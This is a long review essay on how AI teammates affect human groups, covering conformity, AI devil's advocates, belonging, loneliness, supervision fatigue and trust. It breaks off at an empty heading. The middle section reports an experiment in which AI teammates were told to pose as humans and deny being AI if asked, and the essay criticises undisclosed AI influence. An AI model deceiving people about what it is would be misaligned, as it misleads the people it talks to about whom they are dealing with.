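In all these comparisons the models answered separately. Agents in a shared channel can also come to agree by reading one another's answers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested this with 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered a multiple-choice question after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the group's in 13.3% of cases, and in 17.4% when the researchers labelled the others as fellow AI assistants. Labelling them as human made no significant difference. One small model switched 41% of the time, while none of the others did so more than 17% of the time.

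People also give in to a wrong majority. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants to compare the lengths of lines after they heard several others give an obviously wrong answer, and they went along with it about 32% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, that fell to about 5.5%. But the models in Soffer and colleagues' study gave in more often with such an ally than without one when the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally was an outsider. A person who contradicts several agreeing agents therefore can't assume that another agent will take the correction seriously.

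Asking the models to reason before they answered cut their rate of giving in from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. Soffer and colleagues also recommend collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others. This stops agents from copying each other, but it can't remove mistakes they share from training. A team that wants a second opinion on an agent's work would probably do better to ask a person, or at least to give another agent different documents.

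### When people follow the AI

People in a team may also move towards an AI's opinion. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* by giving 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several others. Some participants answered without hearing anyone else's view. Others joined a video call with six people who were secretly working for the researchers. On 12 of the dilemmas, all six gave an answer that most people would reject. The remaining participants heard those answers from what they believed was an AI system, with either no justification or a sentence or two of it.

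When the AI gave only its answers, it influenced people much less than the human majority did. Adding reasons significantly increased its influence, which then no longer differed significantly from the majority's. In interviews, people who had heard only its answers tended to dismiss it as badly trained or as a "soulless machine", while those who had heard its reasons often credited it with a good knowledge of ethics.

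Participants said their answer aloud and then wrote one down privately. In the group that faced the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people often agreed in public but kept their own view. In the two AI groups, 2.6% or fewer differed. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons can change people's minds, while a human majority often changes only what people say. But the answers also matched among people who heard the AI without reasons and mostly ignored it, so the match may just mean that people felt no need to please a machine.

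The experiment has other limits. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, so the results concern what people believed they were hearing. The human majority never gave reasons, and the AI's arguments might have been just as persuasive from a person. With only about 40 people in each group, the human majority could still have had a noticeably stronger effect than the AI with reasons. The description of the scoring is also confusing, because the score measures how far answers lay from ones based on the group that faced no pressure, yet the paper treats a small distance as a sign of conformity. The dilemmas have no agreed solution, so the experiment can't show whether following the AI made anyone's decisions worse.

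### An AI devil's advocate

Some researchers have tried to use an AI's influence to keep a group from agreeing too soon. The traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the favourite option. This is awkward for a person, who may not believe the objections and may have to make them to a boss. If an AI agent raises the objections instead, no member has to risk a promotion by doing so.

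Early results for AI devil's advocates were mixed. In interviews reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member of a group said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another saw little point in the extra effort if the outcome stayed the same. The paper hypothesizes that moderate challenge improves decisions, while too much tires people and creates ill feeling in the group. Córdova and colleagues' successful facilitator also argued for alternatives when a group agreed quickly. Since it wrote summaries and prompted quiet members as well, its results don't show how much arguing for alternatives helped.

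Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, built on this idea by trying to help a junior member outnumbered by seniors. They put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and asked each group to choose a new team leader and a contractor. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. The junior also believed that the seniors would decide on a bonus for them, so disagreeing seemed to put it at risk.

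Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In one version, the AI posted its own questions and counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about this channel. Lee and colleagues expected it to make juniors feel safer, because nobody could tell that the disagreement came from them.

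The simpler version, in which the AI raised its own objections, worked better for the juniors. They rated their overall experience at 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 without AI, and their psychological safety stayed about the same. With the private channel, their experience rating fell to 2.9 and their psychological safety dropped from 4.3 to 3.2. These averages come from only 12 juniors for each version of the AI.

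The interviews suggest why the private channel backfired. Seniors often paid little attention to the AI, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This didn't harm the junior when the AI was raising its own objections, but when it was passing on the junior's argument, the junior couldn't defend the argument without revealing whose it was. The delay also hurt, because the group might have moved on by the time the AI posted.

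Neither version gave the juniors much power over the result. Across the experiment, about 80% of final decisions matched what the seniors wanted. This doesn't show that the groups decided badly, because no option was objectively best and the juniors had been told which one to prefer. A better test would use a hidden profile task in which the outnumbered member holds the decisive fact. Lee and colleagues suggest also requiring groups to reply to each of the AI's objections before they vote, but they haven't tested whether this would change decisions.

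## How does an AI teammate change the way people treat each other?

In short experiments, people who shared a team with an AI responded less to each other and felt less that they belonged than people in all-human teams. The AI's persona matters a lot, since a dismissive AI made teams feel less safe while an encouraging one did not. Almost all the evidence comes from students and online strangers who worked together for under an hour. In the one study that followed its teams for several weeks, people's first reactions did not predict their later ones well.

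### The most talkative member

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), Nia Nixon of the University of California, Irvine, and six colleagues asked about 80 students to decide by text chat whether to send a rescue team up a mountain. A climber was stuck near the summit, and a storm was approaching. Seventeen teams had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI called Clever Lamarr, instructed to behave like a peer and avoid the service language of a chatbot. Each team had 18 minutes. Partway through, the teams learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), a detailed account of the experiment.

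The researchers used software that compares the meaning of each message with that of earlier ones. It scores each person's responsivity (how much they pick up on what teammates have written), social impact (how much teammates pick up on what they have written) and newness (how much fresh information their messages contain). Suppose Priya writes that the storm will reach the summit by four, and Sam replies that the rescuers would have to leave before noon. Sam's reply raises his responsivity and Priya's social impact. If he instead asks whether the climber has insurance, his newness goes up, but he hasn't responded to Priya's warning.

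The AI talked the most in all 16 of its teams, but its messages contained less new information than the students' messages, and less content per message. The students in these teams responded to each other about a third less than students in all-human teams, with responsivity averaging 0.065 compared with 0.098. Their own messages also got less of a response, with social impact averaging 0.068 compared with 0.099. The newness of their messages did not differ significantly from that of students in all-human teams.

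The students' own ratings were consistent with this. Students in teams with an AI rated their sense of belonging (feeling valued, accepted and connected) at 4.58 on average, compared with 5.27 in all-human teams, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They also rated status, meaning how equally members shared voice and influence, significantly lower.

In the AI teams, students felt less valued where the AI took up more of the conversation (r = −0.52). As Graffius (2026) points out in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, the researchers didn't vary how much the AI talked, so this correlation doesn't show that its talking made students feel less valued. If two students felt ignored and fell silent, the AI's share of the conversation would also have been larger.

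Other experiments found similar effects. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier AI teammate, based on GPT-4, tended to dominate discussions with wordy, repetitive contributions, while the people took on more of the social side of the conversation. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised experiment presented as a conference poster in April 2026, students in all-human teams reported learning more from each other and considering everyone's ideas more. People in Ju and Aral's advertising experiment also sent fewer social messages to an AI partner than to a human one (23% fewer in the first version of the paper, according to the United Nations University).

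### Two students or three

The AI teams in the rescue experiment had one student fewer than the others, which could explain part of the results. Suppose each student has a 30% chance of answering any message from a teammate. In a team of three students, a message has a 51% chance of getting at least one human answer (1 − 0.7²). In a team of two students and an AI, the chance is 30%. The writer could reasonably feel less valued, even though nobody has become less responsive.

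The drop in responsivity is harder to explain this way, because responsivity is an average for each person. But the AI's frequent messages also pushed the students' messages further apart. If the software compares each message mainly with the most recent ones, that gap could lower the students' responsivity scores.

SmarterArticles mentions that individual students participated less in the AI teams, although one might expect each person to say more when there are fewer of them. If participation means a share of the team's messages, this result doesn't count against this explanation, because it follows from the AI's share. The AI had the largest share in every team, so it must have sent more than a third of the messages, and the two students must have averaged less than a third each.

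The experiment is more relevant to replacing a human teammate with an AI than to adding an AI to a team. Adding the AI to a team of three students would have kept the number of people constant.

It also tested only one agent, Clever Lamarr, which was fairly weak. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, and could write only about 40 words at a time, so it probably dominated by posting often rather than at length. A better model might have contributed more, or posted less when it had nothing to add. Graffius also notes that the teams had no leader or agreed roles, and that only three of the students who worked with the AI were men.

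### Supportive and contrarian personas

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) compared two AI personas in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*. They recruited 905 adults online and formed 572 groups of three. Each group had either three people, two people and one AI, or one person and two AIs. They did not tell participants that a teammate might be an AI, and every member appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The researchers instructed the AIs to write casually, make occasional spelling mistakes and deny being an AI if someone asked.

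The supportive persona praised ideas, thanked people and invited them to contribute, while the contrarian persona challenged suggestions and interrupted agreement. The experiment isolates the effect of persona better than most because both personas posted on the same schedule and had the same abilities, so any difference between their effects comes from the written instructions.

Each participant did a task alone, discussed it with the group for ten minutes, and then did it again alone. Some ranked 12 items from a plane crash by how much they would help a group survive in freezing woods, a classic exercise with an expert answer. Others decided whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its one passenger to save ten pedestrians. The rest invented a film plot about advanced AI.

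People could barely tell which teammates were AIs. They labelled 30.8% of the AIs and 27.6% of the humans as AI. They believed 52.4% of the AIs and 55.8% of the humans were human, and weren't sure about the rest.

The personas still had clear effects. The table shows how far each kind of mixed group differed from all-human groups, in standard deviations. Participants rated psychological safety, and two researchers who didn't know which groups contained an AI rated the discussions.

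| Group | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two people and a supportive AI | No significant change | 0.59 higher |
| Two people and a contrarian AI | 0.67 lower | 0.86 lower |
| One person and two supportive AIs | No significant change | No significant change |
| One person and two contrarian AIs | 0.88 lower | No significant change |

The "contrarian" persona was more unpleasant than its name suggests. It was instructed to be blunt and mildly dismissive, and sometimes to sound annoyed or indifferent, with phrases such as "whatever". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of polite disagreement. In Lee and colleagues' study, junior members' psychological safety stayed about the same when the AI raised its own objections to a group's plans.

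The experiment also doesn't show that the people treated each other worse. The safety questionnaire asks about the whole team, which included the AI. If Kevin had just brushed off someone's idea, that person might give the team a low rating even though Stuart was friendly. The discussion ratings also covered the AI's messages. Raters gave low marks when members dismissed ideas or talked past each other, so a contrarian AI could lower a group's score, and a supportive one could raise it, without changing anything the people wrote.

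Yan and colleagues also tried to find out how the contrarian persona made people feel less safe. They counted the words in the AIs' messages that expressed emotion, conflict, politeness and so on, but these counts explained little of the drop. They suggest that turn-taking or the timing of replies may have mattered more, but both personas followed the same schedule, which counts against this. A simpler explanation is that word counts miss a lot, such as how hurtful a one-word "really?" can be in reply to a suggestion.

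The hostile discussions did not make people's own work significantly worse. In the film and car tasks, no kind of AI significantly changed how much individuals improved between their first and second attempts. In the survival task, people with one human teammate and a contrarian AI improved about 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups, and people with two supportive AIs improved about 0.62 standard deviations more.

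Yan and colleagues see a trade-off in which a critical teammate improves analysis while harming relations within the team. But criticism can't be the whole explanation, because two supportive AIs produced a significant gain and two contrarian ones did not. The answers may have been in the AIs' training data, since the exercise is decades old and appears in textbooks.

Encouragement from an AI teammate may have some benefit of its own. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) reports that people in an ethics discussion gave more reasons and qualifications for their claims when they had a supportive AI teammate. They scored 0.86 on this measure, compared with 0.76 in all-human groups and 0.77 in groups with a contrarian AI. The difference between the supportive and all-human groups was narrowly statistically significant.

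### What should people know about an AI member?

Yan and colleagues use the term "social blindspot" for an AI's influence on people who don't realise it is an AI. They found that the personas' effects remained after adjusting for how well each participant had told the AIs from the humans. A company that adds an AI agent to a group chat without disclosing it can't assume that people will notice, or that those who don't will be unaffected.

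People also need to know what they are dealing with in order to respond sensibly. If Bob is a rude colleague, Stuart may wonder what he did to offend him, or take the matter to a manager. If Bob is an AI agent, Stuart can ask an administrator to change its instructions. Secrecy can hurt real colleagues as well, since participants suspected more than a quarter of the humans of being software. (That figure may be high because the survey asked them to guess.)

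Yan and colleagues argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because personas affect even people who recognise the AI. Their experiment can't establish this, since they never told any group about its AI before the discussion. Guessing afterwards that Bob was software is different from knowing it before Bob's first message. An announcement would probably have some effect. In Lee and colleagues' groups, some senior members ignored the AI's messages because they came from an AI.

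An AI's persona can still matter when people know it is an AI. In a longer study from Irvine, students knew that their teammate was an AI, but their ratings of its helpfulness after every session still depended heavily on its persona.

Most AI teammates at work have their own labelled accounts, so an agent's involvement goes undisclosed mainly when it posts through an employee's account. But a label doesn't show the agent's instructions, which colleagues may also want to know. They can see that Morgan is software without knowing that Dana told it to keep the peace, or to push back on every expense. If Morgan has been instructed to praise people's ideas, its praise is not evidence that an idea is good. Letting the team read the instructions would help them judge how much weight to give its praise.

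### Five weeks with the same agent

The rescue experiment found no sign that the gap between AI teams and all-human teams grew during the chat. The paper concludes that the negative social effect "appears immediate rather than emergent". That may be true of the first 18 minutes, but the result doesn't show what would happen if the same students met again the following week.

Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, followed 17 teams in an undergraduate course over five weeks and analysed data from 48 students. In each session, a team chatted for about ten minutes with the same AI teammate, Alex Ivy, which could join in unprompted. Nine teams had a version that challenged them, for instance by asking a what-if question when they agreed too quickly. Eight had a supportive version, which invited quiet members to speak and pointed out when the others had overlooked someone's contribution.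 The supportive version's rules did not allow it to propose solutions or judge ideas.

The students rated the supportive agent as less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and the difference was large (1.57 standard deviations overall). Some called the supportive agent an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But when students rated how well their own team combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements, teams with the supportive agent started below the other teams and ended above them. The share of positive words in the students' spoken reflections followed the same pattern.

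With only 17 teams, a pattern like this could easily be a coincidence. To check, the researchers made 10,000 random reshuffles of which teams counted as having which agent. About 1.5% of the reshuffles produced a change in ratings as strong as the real one. But the researchers ran this check on the same data in which they had noticed the pattern, so it still needs a test on new teams.

After the first session, the challenging agent looked like the better choice for both the agent and team ratings. After the last session, the better choice depended on which of the two ratings was used. The single-session experiments can't show whether their effects would also change over time. The rescue teams' lost sense of belonging might recover as students learn to talk around the AI, or get worse as the novelty wears off.

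The reversal doesn't prove that the supportive agent helped its teams. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that students may have bonded over a shared annoyance, and teams that rated their agent as less helpful tended to improve more (r = 0.64). The study also had no teams without an agent, so it's possible that new teams get better at working together anyway and that the challenging agent held its teams back.

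After the first session, the researchers relaxed the rules for both versions and rebuilt the part that decided when Alex should speak, because Alex seemed to contribute too little. This further complicates the comparison, since the changes could have helped one version more than the other. The researchers argue that they can't bias the comparison because both versions changed at the same time. However, the supportive version had stricter limits on what it could contribute, and its teams' low starting point comes from before the changes.

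The students also kept some distance from Alex. Whichever version they had, they expressed less agreement and used less social language in their replies to it than in their replies to classmates.

### How much should an agent talk?

The software in *Out of sync* limited Alex to about 30% of a team's turns so that it would not crowd out conversation between the students. This limit was fairly loose, since an equal share in a team of three students and an agent would be 25%. If Alex used its full 30%, the students would average just over 23% each, so Alex could still be the most talkative member.

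Yan and colleagues used different limits. Their AIs checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds and posted half the time, or about 12 messages each in ten minutes. After three messages in a row, an AI had to wait until someone else wrote. None of these experiments compared a limited agent with an unlimited one, so the evidence that limits protect human conversation is indirect.

Limits may also make an agent less popular. The students in *Out of sync* rated Alex as more helpful in sessions when it wrote more, but students in the rescue experiment felt less valued in teams where the AI talked more. Neither finding proves cause and effect, but together they suggest that a company that adjusts an agent to improve its ratings could end up with an agent that talks more and staff who feel less valued. The company would only find this out if it also asked people about their colleagues.

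Counting an agent's messages is a crude way to protect conversation between colleagues. An agent that sends only one message in ten can still answer every question before a colleague gets the chance, and posting a long table at somebody's request doesn't crowd anyone out. A rule about when to speak may work better, such as having the agent wait a few minutes before it answers a question that a colleague could also answer. This would slow some answers, but it would give the junior clerk in Dana's team a chance to show what she knows.

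### Borrowed words

An AI can also affect how people talk to each other after they stop using it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 97 people at a US university answer five customer complaints with ChatGPT's help. Hidden instructions made the chatbot's suggestions either warm and empathetic or formal. Each participant then spent roughly five minutes talking face to face with an interviewer about how a customer service team should handle complaints. The interviewers didn't know which version the participant had used.

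People who have worked on the same complaints will use many of the same words, so the researchers compared each remark with the words the speaker's own chatbot had used and with the words a chatbot in the other style had used with someone else. The word "sorry" came up for 35 people with the empathetic version and three with the formal one. The average remark shared 3.00 words with the speaker's own chatbot and 2.79 with the other, a small but statistically significant difference.

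Riedl and colleagues describe this as about one extra word in a typical 20-word remark, but their averages imply only about one in every five remarks. People may also have been describing an approach they had learned, rather than imitating unconsciously. Someone who has just written five apologies has a good reason to mention apologising when asked how to handle complaints. The effect remained when the researchers left out remarks that referred to the AI, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

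In their second experiment, twenty teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a video call solving a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. At fixed times, they heard recorded messages presented as coming from an AI "Puzzle Master". The messages were either helpful or unhelpful, and the voice sounded either human or robotic. The researchers tracked what the teams called things, such as "gems" or "diamonds", before and after the voice had named them.

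After hearing the Puzzle Master's terms for the main parts of the puzzle, teams used them about 6 percentage points more often, beyond any change in their words for things it hadn't mentioned. The increase was about 15 points when a human-sounding voice gave helpful hints, and roughly zero when a robotic voice gave unhelpful ones. Unhelpful messages still increased teams' use of the Puzzle Master's terms for minor details by about 11 points.

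Riedl and colleagues also report effects on what teams paid attention to, which they measured by tracking when each topic came up in conversation. These effects are unsurprising, since hints are meant to direct attention, and a human quizmaster's hints would presumably do the same. Every team heard the recordings, so the experiment can compare different messages and voices, but not teams with and without an AI.

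Even a small effect on wording could matter if an agent repeats itself for months. Suppose Morgan describes every late payment as a "supplier dispute". Dana and Tom may pick up the phrase, then find it harder to notice that some delays are their own fault. A human clerk can spread a misleading phrase too, but Morgan would use it in every memo, and a company running the same agent in ten departments would spread it to all of them.

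### From strangers to colleagues

None of these experiments involved an established work team, and most recruited students. About 70% of the people in Yan and colleagues' experiment had full-time jobs, but they were strangers using made-up names, and they never had to deal with each other again.

Colleagues who know each other well may be less sensitive to an AI's presence. Someone who has worked with a teammate for six years is unlikely to feel less valued because an agent posted a lot one day. Colleagues can also talk without the agent, over lunch or by phone. They usually have a manager who can tell it to be quiet, and they have time to learn when it is worth listening to.

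But colleagues also have more to lose than two strangers who respond less to each other for 18 minutes. If colleagues stop asking each other questions, they may gradually lose track of who knows what, and a new employee may never find out. Status also matters more at work, because a person whose ideas get no response in meetings may miss out on a promotion.

The findings probably apply best to people in situations like those in the experiments, such as new project teams, temporary staff and remote workers who meet mainly in a shared chat. The effect on wording should carry over more easily than the effect on belonging, because people pick up words from each other in many kinds of conversation. Any team would probably dislike a rude AI, though few companies would deliberately make an agent dismissive.

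A company that adds an agent to an existing team has an advantage over the Irvine researchers because the people stay the same. With the team's consent, it could compare how often colleagues answered each other in the shared channel before and after the agent arrived. Fewer answers wouldn't always be a bad sign. If people now ask the agent where a file is instead of asking each other, they may welcome having fewer interruptions. It would be more worrying if they also stopped asking each other whether a supplier could be trusted.

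## What does working beside AI teammates do to people's wellbeing and motivation?

People who use AI a lot at work tend to report feeling slightly lonelier. In field experiments, three days of heavy AI use made employees lonelier, and in a later trial, two weeks without AI assistants made people slightly less lonely. Researchers have also found boredom among people who go back to working without AI and fatigue among those who check its work. However, one large survey links AI use to greater life satisfaction. Nearly all of these studies concern AI tools, so they can't show the effect of giving an AI a name, a persona or a place in the team.

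AI could make work less pleasant by reducing contact with colleagues, taking over the parts of a job that people enjoy, tiring those who supervise it, or leaving people unsure of their role. These effects are hard to separate. If an AI agent takes over a junior clerk's dealings with suppliers, the clerk may lose company, enjoyable work and a clear role all at once. If she reports being unhappier in a later survey, researchers can't tell from that which loss mattered.

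### Lonelier after three days

To show that AI makes people lonely by reducing contact, researchers would have to vary AI use at random and find that heavier users first talk to colleagues less and then feel lonelier. *No Person Is an Island* (Tang, Koopman and colleagues, 2023) came fairly close, with one survey and three experiments involving 794 people in total. All four studies examined AI tools from 2021 and 2022, which did jobs such as estimating property prices or forecasting budgets and could do far less than today's agents.

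A survey followed 166 engineers at a Taiwanese biomedical company over three weeks. Those who more often worked with AI felt lonelier a week later, and the relatives they lived with reported that these engineers had more insomnia the week after that. This doesn't show that AI was the cause, since the engineers who used it most may also have had the most demanding projects.

In the two field experiments, researchers randomly assigned employees to use AI as much as possible for three working days or to avoid it. The other experiment was an online simulation in which Americans advised a lemonade stand, with or without help from a talking AI. The table shows how strongly AI use correlated with each outcome.

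| Study | Loneliness | Insomnia | Helping colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, Taiwan (166 people) | 0.24 | 0.20 | No clear link (0.10) |
| Field experiment, Indonesia (120) | 0.64 | 0.38 | No clear link (0.12) |
| Simulation, United States (214; expected insomnia and helping) | 0.29 | No clear link (−0.03) | No clear link (−0.06) |
| Field experiment, Malaysia (294) | 0.23 | No clear link (0.04) | No clear link (−0.08) |

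The Malaysian experiment deserves the most weight because it was the largest and its two groups started out alike. It found that loneliness rose by about half a standard deviation, while sleep and helping did not change significantly. In the simulation, the people who got the AI were older and much less inclined to avoid close relationships (r = −0.52), a trait the researchers had measured beforehand. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, so the random assignment may have gone wrong.

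In Tang and colleagues' data from Malaysia, AI use affected helping in two ways that cancelled out. It raised people's wish for company by 1.47 points, and each of those points went with 0.10 more points of helping, or about 0.15 in total. It also raised loneliness by 0.70 points, and each of those points went with 0.22 fewer points of helping, again about 0.15 in total. Tang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI use leads to more helping, because it makes people want company and people who want company help more. The effects on sleep also cancelled out, since lonelier people slept worse and people who wanted company slept better.

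Reduced contact can't easily explain the loneliness either. In both field experiments, the employees who used AI reported about as much contact with coworkers as those who avoided it. Tang and colleagues think people expect social signals, such as a smile, from anything that behaves like a coworker, and feel deprived when none come. They acknowledge that their studies can't confirm this. The employees also knew which group they were in, and this may have influenced their answers.

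If this explanation is right, an AI teammate with a persona that jokes and says thank you might supply some of the missing signals, or it might raise people's expectations and then disappoint them. The effect may also differ from person to person. In Malaysia, loneliness rose most among employees who tend to worry about being abandoned and did not rise significantly among those who worry little about this.

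### Two weeks without AI

Later research on AI tools has found a weaker link with loneliness. Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, analysed a US government survey of 6,238 workers from March 2026. About 28% of those who used AI at work felt lonely at least sometimes, compared with 25% of those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Only after the researchers adjusted for differences such as income and education were workers who used AI for more kinds of task more likely to feel lonely, by 13% for each standard deviation increase. The survey took place at a single time, so the link may arise because lonely people use AI more. AI use had no significant link with psychological distress.

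A trial that took AI away gives better evidence about social contact. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly to get things done. A browser extension blocked their access to AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, chosen randomly. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also had more in-person contact with others. Two weeks after the trial, that group was still less lonely than the one-day group. Their mood, general wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly.

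Some participants said they asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to ChatGPT. This fits the idea that AI displaces contact with other people, although only about 8% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned it. The trial covered life outside work as well, so much of the extra contact may have been with family. The dropout rate was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), which could have distorted the comparison. The trial also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week.

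*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked 248 office workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI and rate how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help. Imagining using AI lowered their ratings by an average of 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and not significant when people wanted reassurance about their work or were looking up a fact. People also felt less connected to the colleague when they imagined using AI.

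The participants were 0.31 points more willing to ask for help if they had used the AI in a workspace that colleagues could see than if they had used it privately. If the scenarios were evenly split between the two, shared use lowered willingness to ask by only about 0.09 points compared with having no AI. Participants explained that colleagues would already know the background and could see that they had tried. Colleagues can also see exchanges with an AI teammate in a team channel, so it may do less than a private chatbot to discourage people from asking each other for help. But participants were reporting what they would do in imaginary situations, and the Irvine students who shared a chat with an AI teammate tended to feel less belonging than students in all-human teams.

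### When the AI gets the interesting part

An agent could also make a job duller by taking over the tasks that people like. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same amount of AI help but varying which tasks it covers. If this is right, people should enjoy their work less when the AI does the interesting tasks than when it does routine tasks such as filing.

Four experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 measured how people feel when they go back to working alone after using AI. According to Fortune (2025), the experiments involved 3,500 participants and tasks such as writing a Facebook post or a performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, and others had no AI for either. Those who had used ChatGPT reported an 11% decline in intrinsic motivation, which is interest in the work for its own sake, and a 20% rise in boredom.

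Dataconomy (2025) reports that AI improved people's work while they used it, but that the gain disappeared when they worked alone. In some cases, the work they then did alone was slightly worse than that of people who had never used AI. But they felt more in control without the AI.

These results show a downside of switching back to work without AI, rather than of working with AI itself. Writing an email from scratch may feel tedious just after a chatbot has written one for you. An employee who has an agent all day might never notice this. It would matter more to someone like Dana, if Morgan prepares the invoices but she still has to write the annual budget herself. The experiments lasted for only two tasks, so they can't show whether the boredom fades or builds up over months.

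Other evidence suggests that wellbeing and motivation depend partly on how people and AI divide the work. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) reports that writers can be less satisfied and produce worse work when they play only a passive part in the early creative stage. Stronger writers may suffer more from being left out. Lee, Yin and Jia (2026) likewise conclude that the psychological effects of AI depend on how people use it, and that active collaboration may preserve their sense of competence and connection to the work. Both studies concern AI tools, but an AI teammate could make the problem worse because it can start a task before anyone has considered who would enjoy doing it.

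### The strain of supervising agents

An employee with several agents may spend much of the day reading their output and deciding whether to accept it. A good test of whether this is tiring would randomly vary how many agents people supervise, keep the total amount of work constant, and measure fatigue and mistakes. But the best-known study is a survey, which Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) reported in the *Harvard Business Review* article *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. They work mainly for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on how to introduce AI and so could profit from concern about the problem and from demand for help fixing it.

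Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers that covered AI tools as well as agents. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity. Some described a "buzzing" feeling, headaches or trouble concentrating. Respondents judged for themselves whether AI was the cause. They could also answer yes if they had felt this way only once, so the figure doesn't show how many workers are regularly exhausted.

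In *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), people whose AI work needed close oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among those with "brain fry", 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. People reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and lower productivity with four or more. These are all correlations. The people who supervise the most AI may already have had the heaviest workloads, and a badly run company might both buy too many tools and drive its staff away.

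According to BCG's summary of the survey, AI can also help people avoid emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks and leaves time for more creative ones. Rogelberg contrasts high-oversight work, such as reading and interpreting a model's text, with an agent that completes administrative tasks. An agent that needs little checking may therefore be less tiring than a chatbot. Dana could make her day easier by approving Morgan's packets without opening the supplier's letter, but she would miss the mistakes her review is meant to catch.

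A longer study is consistent with the BCG survey. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a US technology company with 200 employees. Rogelberg reports that AI tools increased workloads there, which led to more burnout, and blurred the line between work and free time. The researchers suggest limiting AI work to set parts of the day. Their findings concern heavier workloads as much as supervising software, and the exhaustion at this one company may have had other causes.

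### Doubt about one's own role

People may also question the purpose of their role if an agent can do much of their job. Researchers could test whether the way the agent is presented causes this doubt by varying only its label and asking people how clear and valuable they find their own role.

AI tools could make people less sure what their job involves and more confident that they can do it. *Dual pathways of generative AI use* considers both possibilities and cites earlier research in which working with AI eased employees' workload, so they could take on more responsibilities. A buyer who can suddenly draft contracts with AI may feel more capable but less sure whether drafting them is now part of the job.

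*The New Social Image* (2026) examines a situation closer to working with AI teammates. Participants watched videos of a team meeting that included an AI and rated how the people in it would feel about their work, either from their own point of view or as a colleague. When the AI was less competent or took less initiative, participants generally gave higher ratings for ownership of the work, meaning and job satisfaction, and saw the team's roles as more balanced. Companies may therefore find that the qualities that make an agent useful also make people feel less needed. But the participants only watched a meeting, and people who rely on a capable agent every day may also value the time it saves.

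van Zelderen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When AI gets Personal*, studied how employees responded to humanlike AI agents in a virtual workspace. Their feelings ranged from connection and amusement to frustration and a sense of worthlessness. The agents' appearance raised expectations, and people could be more disappointed when an agent that looked human didn't behave like one. This suggests that presentation matters in its own right, although a range of reactions doesn't show how common each one is or how long it lasts.

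### Lonelier but more satisfied

Some findings are positive. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found their work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked directly with AI as a teammate, took an active part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. In the US government survey, Bather and colleagues found that people who used AI for more kinds of task were more satisfied with their lives, by 0.11 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of use. The professionals in the Procter & Gamble experiment also reported a bigger rise in positive emotions with a chatbot than without one.

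People who work with AI can be both lonelier and more satisfied. Someone who finishes a report quickly may be pleased to go home early and still miss the colleague who used to help with it. Companies may also give AI first to people with good jobs, who would be more satisfied anyway. The government survey can't rule this out because workers weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

A more direct test of motivation began in December 2025. In *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025) registered an experiment in which people design a book cover with either another participant or ChatGPT, assigned at random. They will compare how much the two groups enjoy the work for its own sake. The experiment tests the effect of replacing a human partner with AI, but not the effect of giving the AI a persona.

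## When do working teams come to trust an AI teammate?

People seem to trust an AI teammate for particular jobs rather than as a whole. In the most detailed workplace study of an AI teammate, Google employees were more patient with the agent when they felt they had chosen it, and grew wary when it shared unfinished work or commented on their tone. In experiments, just calling a teammate an AI slightly lowered some kinds of trust, though which kinds varied between experiments. None of these studies measured a working team's trust more than once, so we can learn little from them about how that trust grows or fades.

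### Competence, discretion and motives

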